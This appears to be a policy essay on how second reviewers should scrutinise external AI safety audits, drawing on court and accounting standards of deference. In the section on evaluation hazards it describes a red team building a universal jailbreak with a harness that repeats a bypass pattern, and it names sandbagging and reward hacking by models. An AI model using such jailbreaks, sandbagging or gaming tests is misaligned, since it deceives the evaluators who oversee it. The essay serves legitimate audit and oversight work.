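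Time can matter as much as depth. Evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo and the AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is little time to fix a faulty test and run it again.

The access a second reviewer needs depends on the finding. Checking the auditor's addition of the scores needs no model access. Repeating a test needs at least the auditor's level of access and the same version of the model, so the contract should require the developer to keep that version available even after a newer one replaces it. A reviewer who doubts a finding that a model is below the threshold should ask for more access than the auditor had, because an identical test would probably miss the same things.

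AEF-1, a 2025 standard for the minimum conditions of external evaluations, is too general to settle these questions. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", but Charnock and colleagues observe that neither it nor the EU Code specifies when each kind of access is necessary. A contract can cite AEF-1 as a minimum, but should also list the model version, the tools and the number of days.

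### Access to staff

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised these limits in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and said that employees "help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

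Anthropic has gone further with METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch story, reports that the company encourages its employees to share information with METR's six researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This arrangement is much better for finding problems nobody thought to ask about. A developer can reasonably object that casual remarks are often wrong, but an evaluator can check them before publishing.

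Permission to talk may not be enough if employees fear for their jobs. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* mentions that several researchers lost their jobs over passing confidential information to METR, but gives neither OpenAI's account nor theirs, so readers can't tell whether they broke a clear rule or misjudged a vague one. Either way, other employees may now be more careful with outsiders. An agreement should specify in writing what staff may tell the reviewer, and promise that nobody who stays within those limits will be disciplined.

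Private interviews, which METR asked developers to allow in October 2026, would help too. Reuters reports that the labs were instead discussing having their employees observe embedded teams at work. A second reviewer also needs to interview the auditor's staff, who may remember why they dropped a test. Those staff can talk freely only if the developer releases them from their duty of confidentiality.

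### Confidentiality

The developers' fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator that works for several labs may accidentally pass what it learns at one to another, and each new reviewer gives thieves another target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

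Most of the options restrict who sees the information or where they see it. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Developers can also insist on a reading room at their offices or a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where the reviewer can analyze data without the developer handing it over. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all the parties to be online at the same time. A reading room is simpler, provided the developer lets the reviewer keep notes.

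The labs have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but it would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators and prevent them from comparing developers. Assigning different people to each company would give much of the same protection with smaller drawbacks.

### The right to publish

At one extreme, the developer approves the whole report. A contract that Reuters saw was somewhat narrower, barring the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. At the other extreme, the evaluator can publish whatever it wants, which no developer is likely to accept. Most of the argument is about arrangements in between, where the evaluator controls the conclusions and the developer can remove some of the evidence.

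These arrangements have changed over the course of METR's work with Anthropic. In October 2025, METR (2025) found the redactions in Anthropic's pilot sabotage report justified on balance and accurately marked. In March 2026, reviewing a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had the unredacted text and judged the redactions on their scope, their materiality, the stated reasons for them, and the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's. But METR's May 2026 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report.

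METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. A second reviewer who reads such a statement at least knows where important information was removed.

The bargaining became public in October. Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' publications as late as 5 October. Anthropic said that account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. On 14 October, METR proposed timely publication and openness about both redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings and that METR could publicly question redactions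 without revealing the redacted material.

Not all of Anthropic's other evaluators get these rights. Those in the lowest of its three tiers, such as SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. A new evaluator may well misread internal data, but Anthropic could be given a chance to correct factual errors before publication without also getting a veto.

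### What the November redactions left to check

METR's report of 5 November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows that an evaluator can be free to state its conclusions yet able to publish little of its evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that, according to METR, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. A German version of METR's redaction statement, in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used that right and included a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss.

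Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026). He argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show others how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR complained that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal for such an important question. McCandlish also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluations, so these redactions do not show how Anthropic will use its narrower powers under the October agreement.

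A second reviewer with only the published report could check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, and could recalculate the trend for models already on sale. The reviewer could not check the scores of unreleased models, or how METR interpreted the unpublished evidence. A second opinion would be most useful on that interpretation, because METR said much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

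McCandlish's argument is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a single reviewer bound by the same secrecy as METR. Auditors could ask from the start for a clause that lets a named second reviewer see the unredacted file under the auditor's own confidentiality terms. Apollo's agreement would also benefit from such a clause, since OpenAI may redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

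### The right to disagree

Reviewers also need the right to state publicly where they disagree and whether anyone has responded. After recommending changes to OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, METR (2025) reported that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for classifying a model as highly capable and instead described its decisions as "a holistic process". METR also recorded that it had raised this concern again, so a later reviewer can start from that unresolved point. Reviewers may also disagree with a main conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think a section of Anthropic's risk report adequately supported its conclusion.

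Evaluators may also soften their disagreements before anyone else sees them. METR and Redwood told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. A second reviewer should ask for the earlier drafts and the developer's comments, since a change of emphasis can alter how readers understand a finding even if the facts stay the same.

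The auditor deserves similar protection from the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions, and the same procedure would work for an auditor. The auditor could have perhaps two weeks to respond to a draft, and the reviewer would publish any response it did not accept alongside its own report. If the developer ends the review early, the reviewer should be free to announce that too. Otherwise, a developer could avoid an unwelcome result by cancelling the review.

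## How courts and financial auditors decide how far to defer

A reviewer who has the auditor's file will eventually disagree with something in it, and then needs a rule for deciding whose view prevails. Courts have worked on this problem for more than a century, because appeal judges often review evidence that someone else has already weighed. Financial auditors face it whenever they rely on an actuary or an engineer. The rules that courts and financial auditors use do not bind a reviewer of AI audits, and some exist for reasons that do not apply to AI, such as a statute that gives a decision to a particular agency, so a reviewer who borrows a rule should check that the reasons for it also apply.

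### The four main standards

Appeal courts review questions of law afresh. An appeal judge can read a statute as well as a trial judge can, and the statute should mean the same thing in every courtroom, so the appeal court may replace the trial judge's reading simply because it prefers another.

A trial judge's findings of fact get more protection. Under Rule 52(a)(6) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an appeal court may set them aside only if they are "clearly erroneous". Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985), a finding is clearly erroneous if the appeal judges, having looked at all the evidence, have a "definite and firm conviction" that the trial judge made a mistake. They cannot overturn a finding just because they would have decided the case differently. If the evidence allows two reasonable views, the trial judge's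 choice between them cannot be clear error.

The substantial evidence standard applies mostly to facts that a government agency finds after a formal hearing. Since 1938 the Supreme Court has defined substantial evidence as what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion. The judge asks whether a reasonable person could have reached the agency's conclusion, because the legislature gave the decision to the agency. This standard is slightly more deferential than clear error. But in *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999) the Supreme Court said that, apart from the case before it, it had found no case in which a court admitted that the choice between the two standards changed the result. A customer and an auditor should probably not spend long arguing over which of the two phrases to put in their contract.

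Courts also set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary and capricious, a test that focuses on the agency's reasoning. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required an agency to examine the relevant data and connect its findings to its choice. The agency had scrapped a rule requiring cars to have automatic seat belts or airbags, and it had not considered requiring airbags alone. Agencies make the policy choices, but they have to give reasons for them and address the obvious alternatives.

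Suppose an auditor finds that the elicitation was adequate. On fresh review, the reviewer would decide independently whether it was. Under the clear error standard, the reviewer would need a firm conviction that the auditor was wrong to overturn the finding. Under the substantial evidence standard, the reviewer would ask whether a reasonable evaluator could have agreed with the auditor. Under the arbitrary and capricious standard, the reviewer would ask whether the auditor considered the main objections, such as a small token budget, and answered them sensibly.

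### What a transcript leaves out

*Anderson* began in 1975, when a committee of four men and one woman in Bessemer City, North Carolina, chose a recreation director. The four men voted for a 24-year-old recent physical education graduate. The woman voted for Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher with much broader experience. Anderson sued for sex discrimination, and after a two-day trial the judge found that she was the better candidate and that the men had been biased. The appeals court read the same record, thought the job was mainly about athletics, and reversed the decision.

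The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's findings. It thought both views of the job were plausible and would have upheld whichever one a trial judge had adopted. The appeal court was wrong to reweigh the evidence and prefer its own answer.

Another dispute depended on a witness's tone of voice. The trial judge had found that only Anderson faced serious questions about her spouse's feelings. The woman on the committee testified that she had made a "comment" to the male candidate about his new wife. The trial judge took this as a joke, while the appeal court took it as evidence that the committee had asked men the same thing. In the part of the opinion that FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court accepted that the written record did not show which reading was right. It let the trial judge's reading stand because the judge had heard the witness, and her tone might have settled the matter.

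A reviewer of an AI audit is in much the same position when reading the auditor's notes of an interview. But the Supreme Court limited this kind of deference. A judge cannot protect a finding from review merely by calling it a judgement about a witness's honesty, because documents may contradict the witness or the story may make no sense. If an engineer told the auditor that the team had run every planned test, and the logs show that it ran only half, the auditor's good impression of the engineer should count for very little.

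*Anderson* also deals with findings drafted by one of the parties. The trial judge had announced the result and then asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the detailed findings. The Supreme Court disliked this practice, especially when judges copy such drafts word for word, but still treated the findings as the judge's own because the judge had set the framework, the city had objected to the draft at length, and the final version differed considerably from it.

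AI auditors also rely on the developer for much of what they know about a model's training or internal use. When a passage closely follows the developer's account, a reviewer can ask the same questions: did the auditor decide what needed answering, did anyone challenge the account, and did the auditor change it? An AI audit usually has no opposing party to challenge the account. If the answer to all three questions is no, the finding is the developer's, and the auditor's independence is no reason to defer to it.

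### The dispute over documents

In *Anderson*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that appeal courts should defer even to a trial judge who only read documents, although the tone-of-voice argument does not apply there. Some federal appeal courts had concluded otherwise. The Court relied partly on the text of Rule 52, which made no exception for documents, and partly on practical reasons. Trial judges become expert at finding facts through long practice. Repeating their work would add very little accuracy and take up a great deal of court time. The parties have also already put their effort into persuading one judge, and should not have to persuade three more. A month later, an amendment made it explicit that the rule covers findings "based on oral or other evidence".

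Massachusetts courts, by contrast, have distinguished between testimony and documents since the 1890s, because the reason for deference "largely disappears" when the appeal judges can read what the trial judge read. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court reaffirmed this in *Commonwealth vs. Randall Tremblay* (2018). It declined to follow *Anderson*, relying on the fact that Massachusetts had adopted the older federal wording in 1974 and never added the 1985 amendment.

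The facts of *Tremblay* resemble the problems of an AI audit. Boston police questioned a murder suspect, who signed a form waiving his right to silence and then confessed. The police had recorded the wrong room by mistake. Soon afterwards they interviewed him again, this time on camera. To decide whether the waiver was valid, the trial judge had to determine how drunk the man had been at the first interview. The judge heard testimony from three officers and watched the recording of the second interview, in which he found the suspect "quite intoxicated". He inferred that the suspect must have been drunker an hour earlier, and excluded both confessions.

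The appeal judges watched the same recording and saw a lucid man. He was a little unsteady at first, but could stand and mime the blows he had struck without stumbling. He corrected some of the detective's statements. The trial judge had described him as playing with the detective's pen and papers, but the appeal judges saw him grab them to sign the form again. They gave the trial judge's description no deference and rejected it.

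The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court still could not decide the case, because the recording did not cover the hour that mattered. The trial judge's findings from the officers' testimony deserved deference, but the court could not tell how far the recording had influenced them. The judge had also made no finding about testimony that the man was lucid and even strategic in the first interview. So the court sent the case back for new findings in light of its own view of the recording. An auditor who misreads a test log may likewise misjudge the people who explain it, so a reviewer who corrects the reading cannot assume that the auditor's impressions of those people were unaffected by the mistake.

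Two later Massachusetts decisions apply the rule, one to documents alone and the other to mixed evidence. In the *Mazza ruling*, a man seeking a new trial had spent about five years failing to find witnesses, so the hearing had only affidavits and other documents. The court reviewed them afresh, decided that a witness statement would probably have mattered to the jury, and set the verdicts aside. In *Commonwealth v. Jorge German* (2026), the Massachusetts Appeals Court accepted that it can evaluate a recording as well as a trial judge can, but qualified this for cases in which the trial judge considered the recording in light of oral testimony.

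Both sides rely partly on the wording of procedural rules, which an AI reviewer can ignore. *Tremblay*'s practical argument seems stronger when the reviewer can see the evidence exactly as the auditor saw it. The Supreme Court cited no figures for its claim that a second reading adds little accuracy, and in *Tremblay* a second viewing changed the description of the evidence almost completely. That change suggests that a single viewing, even by an experienced judge, can be unreliable, though it doesn't prove that the second description was better.

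Still, some documents are difficult to interpret. A ten-hour log of an AI agent attacking a simulated network is documentary evidence, but a reviewer who has never seen such a log may blame the agent's lack of skill for a failure that a broken tool caused. *Anderson*'s point about expertise then gives the reviewer some reason to defer, although the reviewer can instead hire someone who knows how to read the log.

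### Separating the technical fact from the conclusion

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc. v. Sandoz, Inc.* (2015) shows how a court can review one part of a technical decision afresh and defer on another. Teva owned a patent on a way of making Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug. The patent described the active ingredient as having "a molecular weight of 5 to 9 kilodaltons" but did not specify how to calculate that weight for a mixture of different-sized molecules. Sandoz, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that this omission made the patent too vague to be valid.

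"Molecular weight" in the patent could mean the weight of the most common molecule, the plain average, or an average that counts heavier molecules for more. The trial judge chose the first. Sandoz objected that this meaning did not fit a graph in the patent, where the key gave one curve a weight of 7.7 kilodaltons but the curve peaked at about 6.8. Teva's expert replied that processing the laboratory data would shift the peak slightly, and Sandoz's expert denied it. The trial judge believed Teva's expert. The appeal court reviewed everything from scratch, rejected the explanation, and held the patent invalid.

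The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that this was the wrong way to review the decision. The appeal court could read the patent and its official history afresh and decide for itself what the patent meant. But whether the peak would shift was a question of fact on which experts disagreed. Unless the trial judge's answer to that question was clearly wrong, the appeal court had to accept it, even if it nearly settled the case.

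Under *Teva*, a court reads a patent afresh because a patent, like a contract or a deed, has legal effect, and its meaning is usually a question of law. That reasoning does not extend to documents in general, and a laboratory notebook would not get the same treatment. In an AI audit, the developer's safety policy resembles the patent, so a reviewer can read its definition of a threshold without deferring to anyone. Test logs are more like the notebook, so the case for reading them afresh has to come from *Tremblay*.

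Sandoz argued that separating fact from law is often hard, and that reviewing everything afresh would be simpler. The Supreme Court replied that appeal courts routinely separate the two. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought that interpreting a patent was purely a question of law, like interpreting a statute. Reviewers of AI audits will have similar arguments about "capable of providing meaningful uplift", which involves both a definition and a prediction.

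The U.S. Supreme Court also defended deference on the practical ground that a judge who sits through a whole technical trial has a better chance of learning the science than one who reads a transcript. The opinion itself contains a chemistry error that seems to support this point. The Court illustrated the three methods with ten hypothetical molecules, four of 6 kilodaltons, three of 8 and three of 9. The first method gives 6 and the second 7.5, as the Court calculated. For the third, the Court gave "more than 8", but the standard formula, in which each molecule counts in proportion to its weight, gives 579 ÷ 75, or about 7.72. The error did not affect the decision, but nine judges and their staff had missed it.

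### Overruling one's own examiner

Some reviewers outrank the first decision-maker in the same institution. A company's board may reject its safety team's conclusion, or the head of an evaluation organisation may disagree with the person who ran the tests. *Universal Camera Corp. v. NLRB* (1951) is the leading American case on such disagreements.

An employee of the camera company testified at a hearing of the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces labour law, and the company later fired him. The Board's examiner, who heard the witnesses, did not believe the company had fired him for testifying. The Board, which had only the written record, decided that it had and ordered the company to take him back. The appeal court had to decide whether substantial evidence supported the Board, and it thought it had to ignore the examiner's contrary view in doing so.

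The Supreme Court disagreed. The Board could overrule its examiner without showing clear error, because Congress had made the Board responsible for the decision. But the courts had to consider the whole record, including the examiner's report and the evidence against the Board's conclusion. Evidence for the Board's conclusion might look weaker when an impartial examiner who saw the witnesses had disagreed. When the appeal court reconsidered the case, it sided with the examiner.

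A sensible arrangement for AI developers and evaluators is that whoever is responsible may overrule the people below them but must keep the overruled finding in the file, where a later reviewer can see it. If a board drops its safety team's conclusion from the final report, an outside reviewer cannot know that anyone disagreed. The reviewer also has more reason to scrutinize a reversal when the original finding depended on live observation and the person who reversed it had only read the notes.

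### Judges and the frontiers of science

The US Supreme Court has said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise at the frontiers of science. In that case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear wastes, once permanently buried, would release no radioactivity into the environment. The Court upheld the assumption even though no permanent burial site existed.

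Developers will like that phrase, because almost every finding about a dangerous capability involves a prediction at the frontier of some science. But the Court also deferred because the assumption had a limited purpose, and because the Commission had openly discussed the uncertainties and deliberately overestimated other releases in the same table. Congress had also given the Commission the job, whereas an auditor hired by a developer has no such mandate. If the auditor's report also plays down the uncertainty or contains no margin for error, the argument for extreme deference is weak.

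In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court extended deference to an agency's judgment about how thorough its report should be. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found that the board had not studied closely enough the extra drilling and refining the railway would bring. The Supreme Court reversed, and told judges not to micromanage an agency's reasonable choices about how much to investigate and how far to follow indirect effects.

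The warning is fair, since a reviewer can always think of one more test. But the environmental statute in *Seven County* requires agencies only to consider a project's effects, and lets them approve it even if those effects are bad. In an AI audit, one skipped test may let a dangerous model go on sale without safeguards, so a reviewer should be less tolerant of omissions than the Supreme Court was.

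The European Union's highest court was stricter about predictions in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005). The European Commission had blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of carton packaging, and Sidel, which made machines for plastic bottles. It feared that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to capture the bottle business. A lower court annulled the decision, and the Commission appealed, complaining that the judges had substituted their economic views for its own.

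The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission has some discretion in economic matters, but dismissed the appeal. It held that judges must still check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the conclusions. The court thought these checks especially important for predictions, where the chain from cause to effect is long and hard to see.

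The Supreme Court defers more when a prediction is difficult, while the Court of Justice checks the evidence more carefully. The European approach is better for AI audits. A reviewer does not have to be a better biologist than the auditor to notice that the evidence contradicts itself, that an important test is missing, or that a multiple-choice quiz cannot measure what a novice could do in a laboratory. Checking for missing information is particularly useful because auditors often see only what the developer shows them.

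### Reviewing the procedure or the science

Two American judges had a well-known argument in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) about whether non-experts should look at the science at all. The federal appeal court in Washington voted five to four to uphold an order by the Environmental Protection Agency to reduce the lead in petrol. No single study proved that lead from exhaust fumes harmed the public, and the agency had relied on many studies that together suggested it did.

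Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought that judges without scientific training would be dangerously bad at reviewing technical evidence. He wanted them to review the agency's procedure instead, making sure that it disclosed its data, heard its critics and explained its reasons, so that other scientists could find the mistakes. Judge Harold Leventhal, who summed up his position as "restraint, yes, abdication, no", replied that judges have a duty to learn as much of the science as the case requires, because a court that looks only at procedure may approve a decision that makes no sense.

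The arithmetic in *Teva* supports Bazelon's approach. The approach also suits a customer or a board that can establish whether the auditor was independent, had enough time and answered objections, but cannot judge a test of virology knowledge. It is weaker in AI because it relies on outside experts to find mistakes, and much of the evidence they would need to see is secret. An auditor can also follow every step of a good procedure and still use a faulty automatic grader, and a reviewer would find that fault only by looking at the model's answers.

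Leventhal's approach suits that situation better. A reviewer who reads 50 graded answers alongside an expert will learn more about the grader than one who confirms that the auditor had a written policy on graders. A reviewer with a small budget could combine the two approaches by starting with Bazelon's questions and examining the science wherever the answers are unsatisfactory.

The Supreme Court later limited Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), holding that judges generally may not force agencies to follow more procedures than the law requires. A private reviewer isn't bound by this rule and can put any procedure the parties accept into the contract, as long as it does so before the audit begins.

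### How financial auditors rely on specialists

Accountants have had to settle how far to defer to experts, for people who have no judicial training and must meet a deadline. A financial auditor who checks an insurer's accounts usually cannot calculate its future claims, so an actuary does it. The financial auditor's position is like that of the AI reviewer, and the actuary's is like that of the AI auditor.

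Under the international auditing standard ISA 620, *Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert*, the auditor is solely responsible for the audit opinion, however much of it depends on the expert. The auditor must assess whether the expert is competent and objective, and must understand enough of the field to define the expert's work and judge whether it is adequate. The auditor must also check that the conclusions are reasonable and consistent with the other evidence, that the important assumptions and methods make sense, and that any important source data are complete and accurate. If the work is inadequate, the auditor must arrange further work or get the evidence another way.

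AS 1210, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has similar rules for American audits in which the auditor hires an outside specialist, but it is more specific about conflicts of interest. If the specialist's relationship with the company could affect the specialist's objectivity, the auditor must test the data, assumptions and methods more thoroughly or hire another specialist. Another of the Board's standards, AS 1105, covers specialists who work for the company and also requires the auditor to evaluate the data, assumptions and methods.

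The accounting standards are more practical than the legal ones because they list what to check. They also make deference depend on the specialist's work and independence, whereas a trial judge receives deference largely because of the office they hold. An AI auditor holds no such office, so the accounting model fits better. However, it assumes that the specialist belongs to an established profession. An actuary, for example, has passed examinations and uses methods that other actuaries would recognise. AI evaluators have no comparable qualification, so a reviewer will have to judge their competence from their earlier work.

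### Testing the arguments for deference

An auditor's better view of the evidence is a reason to defer only if the auditor saw something the reviewer cannot see, it matters to the finding, and the auditor used it. All three conditions may hold for an auditor who spent a day watching a biologist work with a model. The first fails for a saved score file, because the reviewer can open it too. It can also fail when the auditor did not look at the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, for example, had to leave much of their reading on the Hugging Face attack to AI agents, so a reviewer with the same transcripts and another month would have a better view than they did.

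Dependence on the developer weakens the argument further. Apollo will know more about OpenAI than a reviewer who meets nobody there, but OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, so Apollo's view may be slanted. A reviewer can properly defer to Apollo on what those employees said and still doubt that they were representative.

Expertise is a stronger reason to defer in AI than in most courtrooms, because an evaluator knows far more about the subject than a hospital board does. But expertise justifies deference only if it makes the answers more accurate, and in AI evaluation that is often uncertain. People become good at judgements when they find out whether they were right. Evaluators find out quickly on practical matters, such as whether a harness works or an agent has cheated. They rarely find out whether they were right that a model is below a threshold, since a capability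 they missed may go unused for years. Even expert measurements can change a lot, as METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 did.

This suggests deferring to evaluators more on how to run evaluations than on their predictions, roughly the reverse of *Baltimore Gas*. The best objection is the fact that the reviewer's own predictions have no better record. That is a reason for the reviewer to report that the evidence does not settle the question instead of giving a different answer, but it does little to justify accepting the auditor's prediction as established.

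An auditor's expertise is also a weaker reason to defer when the reviewer has expertise of its own. In *Teva*, the Supreme Court cited a judge's observation that appeal judges lack the tools of a trial judge, who can question the experts, watch the invention work, or appoint an independent expert. A regulator such as the EU's AI Office can do the equivalent of all three. A technically competent reviewer's main remaining reason to defer is that the auditor has spent longer with the model.

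Deferring to save money makes sense if repeating the work is expensive, rarely improves the answer, and uses money that would do more good elsewhere. Courts hear so many cases that a second trial in each would overwhelm them, but only a few companies make frontier models, and they release new ones at most every few months. A reviewer cannot repeat weeks of red teaming, but rereading a sample of transcripts may take only a few days. An error could also do much more harm. Back pay in *Anderson* came to about $30,000, whereas a wrong finding that a model cannot help build a biological weapon might lead to many deaths. Saving money is a reason to review selectively, but it gives little support to accepting findings unread.

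Finality is the weakest of the four arguments. In *Anderson*, the Supreme Court called the trial the "main event", at which both sides had every reason to present their best case. In an AI audit, the developer normally supplies the evidence and comments on the draft, while the people the model might harm have no representative and cannot question witnesses. The argument also depends on the facts not changing. The trial judge in *Anderson* was deciding what happened in 1975, but an auditor's finding may be out of date as soon as someone builds a better harness for the same model.

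Developers have a legitimate interest in a settled answer, since they cannot plan a release if each review leads to another. A fixed deadline would protect that interest without requiring the reviewer to accept a finding it thinks is wrong.

Deference also makes it harder for a developer to escape an unfavourable audit by choosing its second reviewer. The judgments do not mention this advantage, because litigants cannot normally choose their appeal judges. If a developer can choose a reviewer who is free to ignore the auditor and start afresh, it can keep commissioning reviews until one finds the model safe. This is harder when reviewers need good reasons to overturn an unfavourable finding. The same requirement would also protect a careless favourable finding, which benefits the developer, so a reviewer should need stronger reasons to lower the auditor's estimate of the danger than to raise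 it.

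## Dividing an audit report into findings and choosing the scrutiny for each

A reviewer who applies one standard of review to a whole audit report will trust some parts too much and others too little. In *Teva*, the Supreme Court avoided this by separating a disputed point of chemistry from the meaning of the patent. A reviewer usually needs to divide an audit report into more than two parts.

### An invented specimen

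Suppose an auditor tests whether a model could help someone with no technical training attack computer networks. The auditor gives the model 50 tasks, each of which requires breaking into a practice system and finding a hidden string of text, called a flag. The model solves 14. The developer's policy sets the threshold at 25, so the auditor reports "threshold not reached".

According to the appendix, the software recorded 20 flags, but the auditor scored 6 of them as failures because the model had used unintended shortcuts. The model refused to continue in 4 other tasks, hit a broken tool in 3, and tried and failed in the remaining 23. A penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems, also spent two days working through failed tasks with the model and giving it hints. She concluded that it lost track of any plan with more than a few steps.

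The auditor's conclusion depends on five findings, and releasing the model without further safeguards depends on a sixth.

| Finding | In the specimen | Who is better placed to judge | Evidence | Standard of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw results | The software recorded 20 flags in 50 tasks | Auditor and reviewer equally | Score files and run logs | Fresh review |
| Scoring | 6 flags do not count; refusals and broken tasks are failures | Reviewer and auditor equally on the rules; auditor on what the tester saw | Scoring rules, transcripts, tester's notes | Fresh review of the rules; clear error for live observations |
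| Elicitation | The auditor drew out the model's best performance | Auditor, if it can show its effort | Settings tried and dropped, budgets, tester's notes | Check of the auditor's reasons if the effort is on record; otherwise no deference |
| Task validity | The tasks stand in for real attacks | Security experts, whoever employs them | Account of likely attackers, scores of human testers, expert opinion | Close check that the evidence is accurate, complete and able to support the finding |
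| Threshold | A score of 14 is below the threshold | Auditor and reviewer equally | The developer's policy or the law | Fresh review |
| Remaining risk | The model needs no further safeguards | Whoever is responsible for the decision | Likely harms, benefits, existing safeguards | No deference to the auditor |

The Frontier Model Forum's three ways of confirming a developer's assessment would also work for an auditor's findings. Repeating the tests suits findings about the raw results, the scoring and the elicitation, although the Forum says assessors mostly save it for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Reviewing the methods suits findings about task validity, and tracing the reasoning suits findings about the threshold and the remaining risk.

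### What the test was for

Before using the table, the reviewer should establish what kind of claim the auditor was testing. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 distinguishes three:

- A capability claim is about what a model can do with the strongest credible set-up, including the tools and budget that a capable user would have.
- A safeguard claim is about whether a model's protections withstand the strongest credible attack by a particular kind of adversary.
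- A comparison claim is about how models perform under the same conditions, so the tasks, scoring and budget must stay fixed.

"Threshold not reached" is a capability claim. If the auditor used the same plain harness it uses for every model, the score of 14 is good evidence only for comparing the model with others. If the model refused four tasks because the auditor had left the model's safeguards on, those refusals are evidence about the safeguards but give little evidence of what the model could do without them.

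OpenAI's example for safeguards is the AI Security Institute's work on GPT-5.5. The Institute's red team used Codex to build a harness that inserted the same bypass pattern into each exchange across many turns. They used it to find a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats a model's safeguards across many prompts. A test with simpler prompts might have found the safeguards sound, but that finding would have applied only to people who use simple prompts.

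The playbook also lists five hazards that can make a score misleading: reward hacking, sandbagging, refusals, contamination and broken problems. Contamination means that the tasks or their answers appeared in the model's training data, or that the model could look them up during the test. A broken problem is one the model cannot fairly solve, for example because a file is missing or the scoring depends on an unstated requirement.

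The hazards differ in how much they threaten the specimen's conclusion. Contamination and undetected reward hacking would mean the reported 14 is too high, so the model would still be below the threshold. Refusals, sandbagging and broken problems would mean it is too low, so a reviewer short of time should look for those first. If a report concluded that a model had crossed the threshold, the reviewer should look for contamination and reward hacking first.

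The playbook comes from a developer whose own models undergo such tests. Its list is sensible, but it omits a problem that can arise on the developer's side. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators may unknowingly test a degraded version of a model, for instance because the company running it has compressed or misconfigured it. The guidance suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores. This should catch accidents, but it is less useful against a developer that wants a low score.

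### Counting and scoring

The reviewer has no reason to defer to the auditor on the raw results, because anyone with the files can count the flags. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs of what the model did, the model version and settings, and separate logs for any AI system that graded the answers. The reviewer can also recalculate the statistics. If the 50 tasks are a fair sample of similar tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for a score of 14 is about 9 to 21, so chance alone probably does not explain why the model fell short of 25.

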